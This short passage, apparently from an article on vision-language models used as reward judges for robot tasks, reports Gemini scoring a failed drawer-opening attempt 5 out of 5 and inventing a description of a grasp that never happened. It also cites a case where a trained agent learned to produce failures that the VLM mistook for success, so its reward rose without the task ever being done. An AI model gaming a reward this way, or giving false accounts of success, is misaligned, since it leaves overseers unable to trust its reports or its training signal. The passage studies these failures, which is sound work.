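Some of Gemini's mistakes were hallucinations. In one attempt, the arm fell beside the drawer's handle and the drawer stayed closed, but Gemini gave the attempt 5 out of 5. When asked to describe the video, Gemini wrote that the gripper had closed around the handle and pulled. In another attempt, the drawer opened, but Gemini gave the attempt a 2.

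Mean absolute error counts these two kinds of mistake equally, but rewarding a failure is riskier because training can make that failure more common. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes an extreme case in which an agent trained on a nut-assembly task using a VLM's yes-or-no reward. Its reward rose during training, but it never completed the task because it had learned to produce the failures that the VLM mistook for success.
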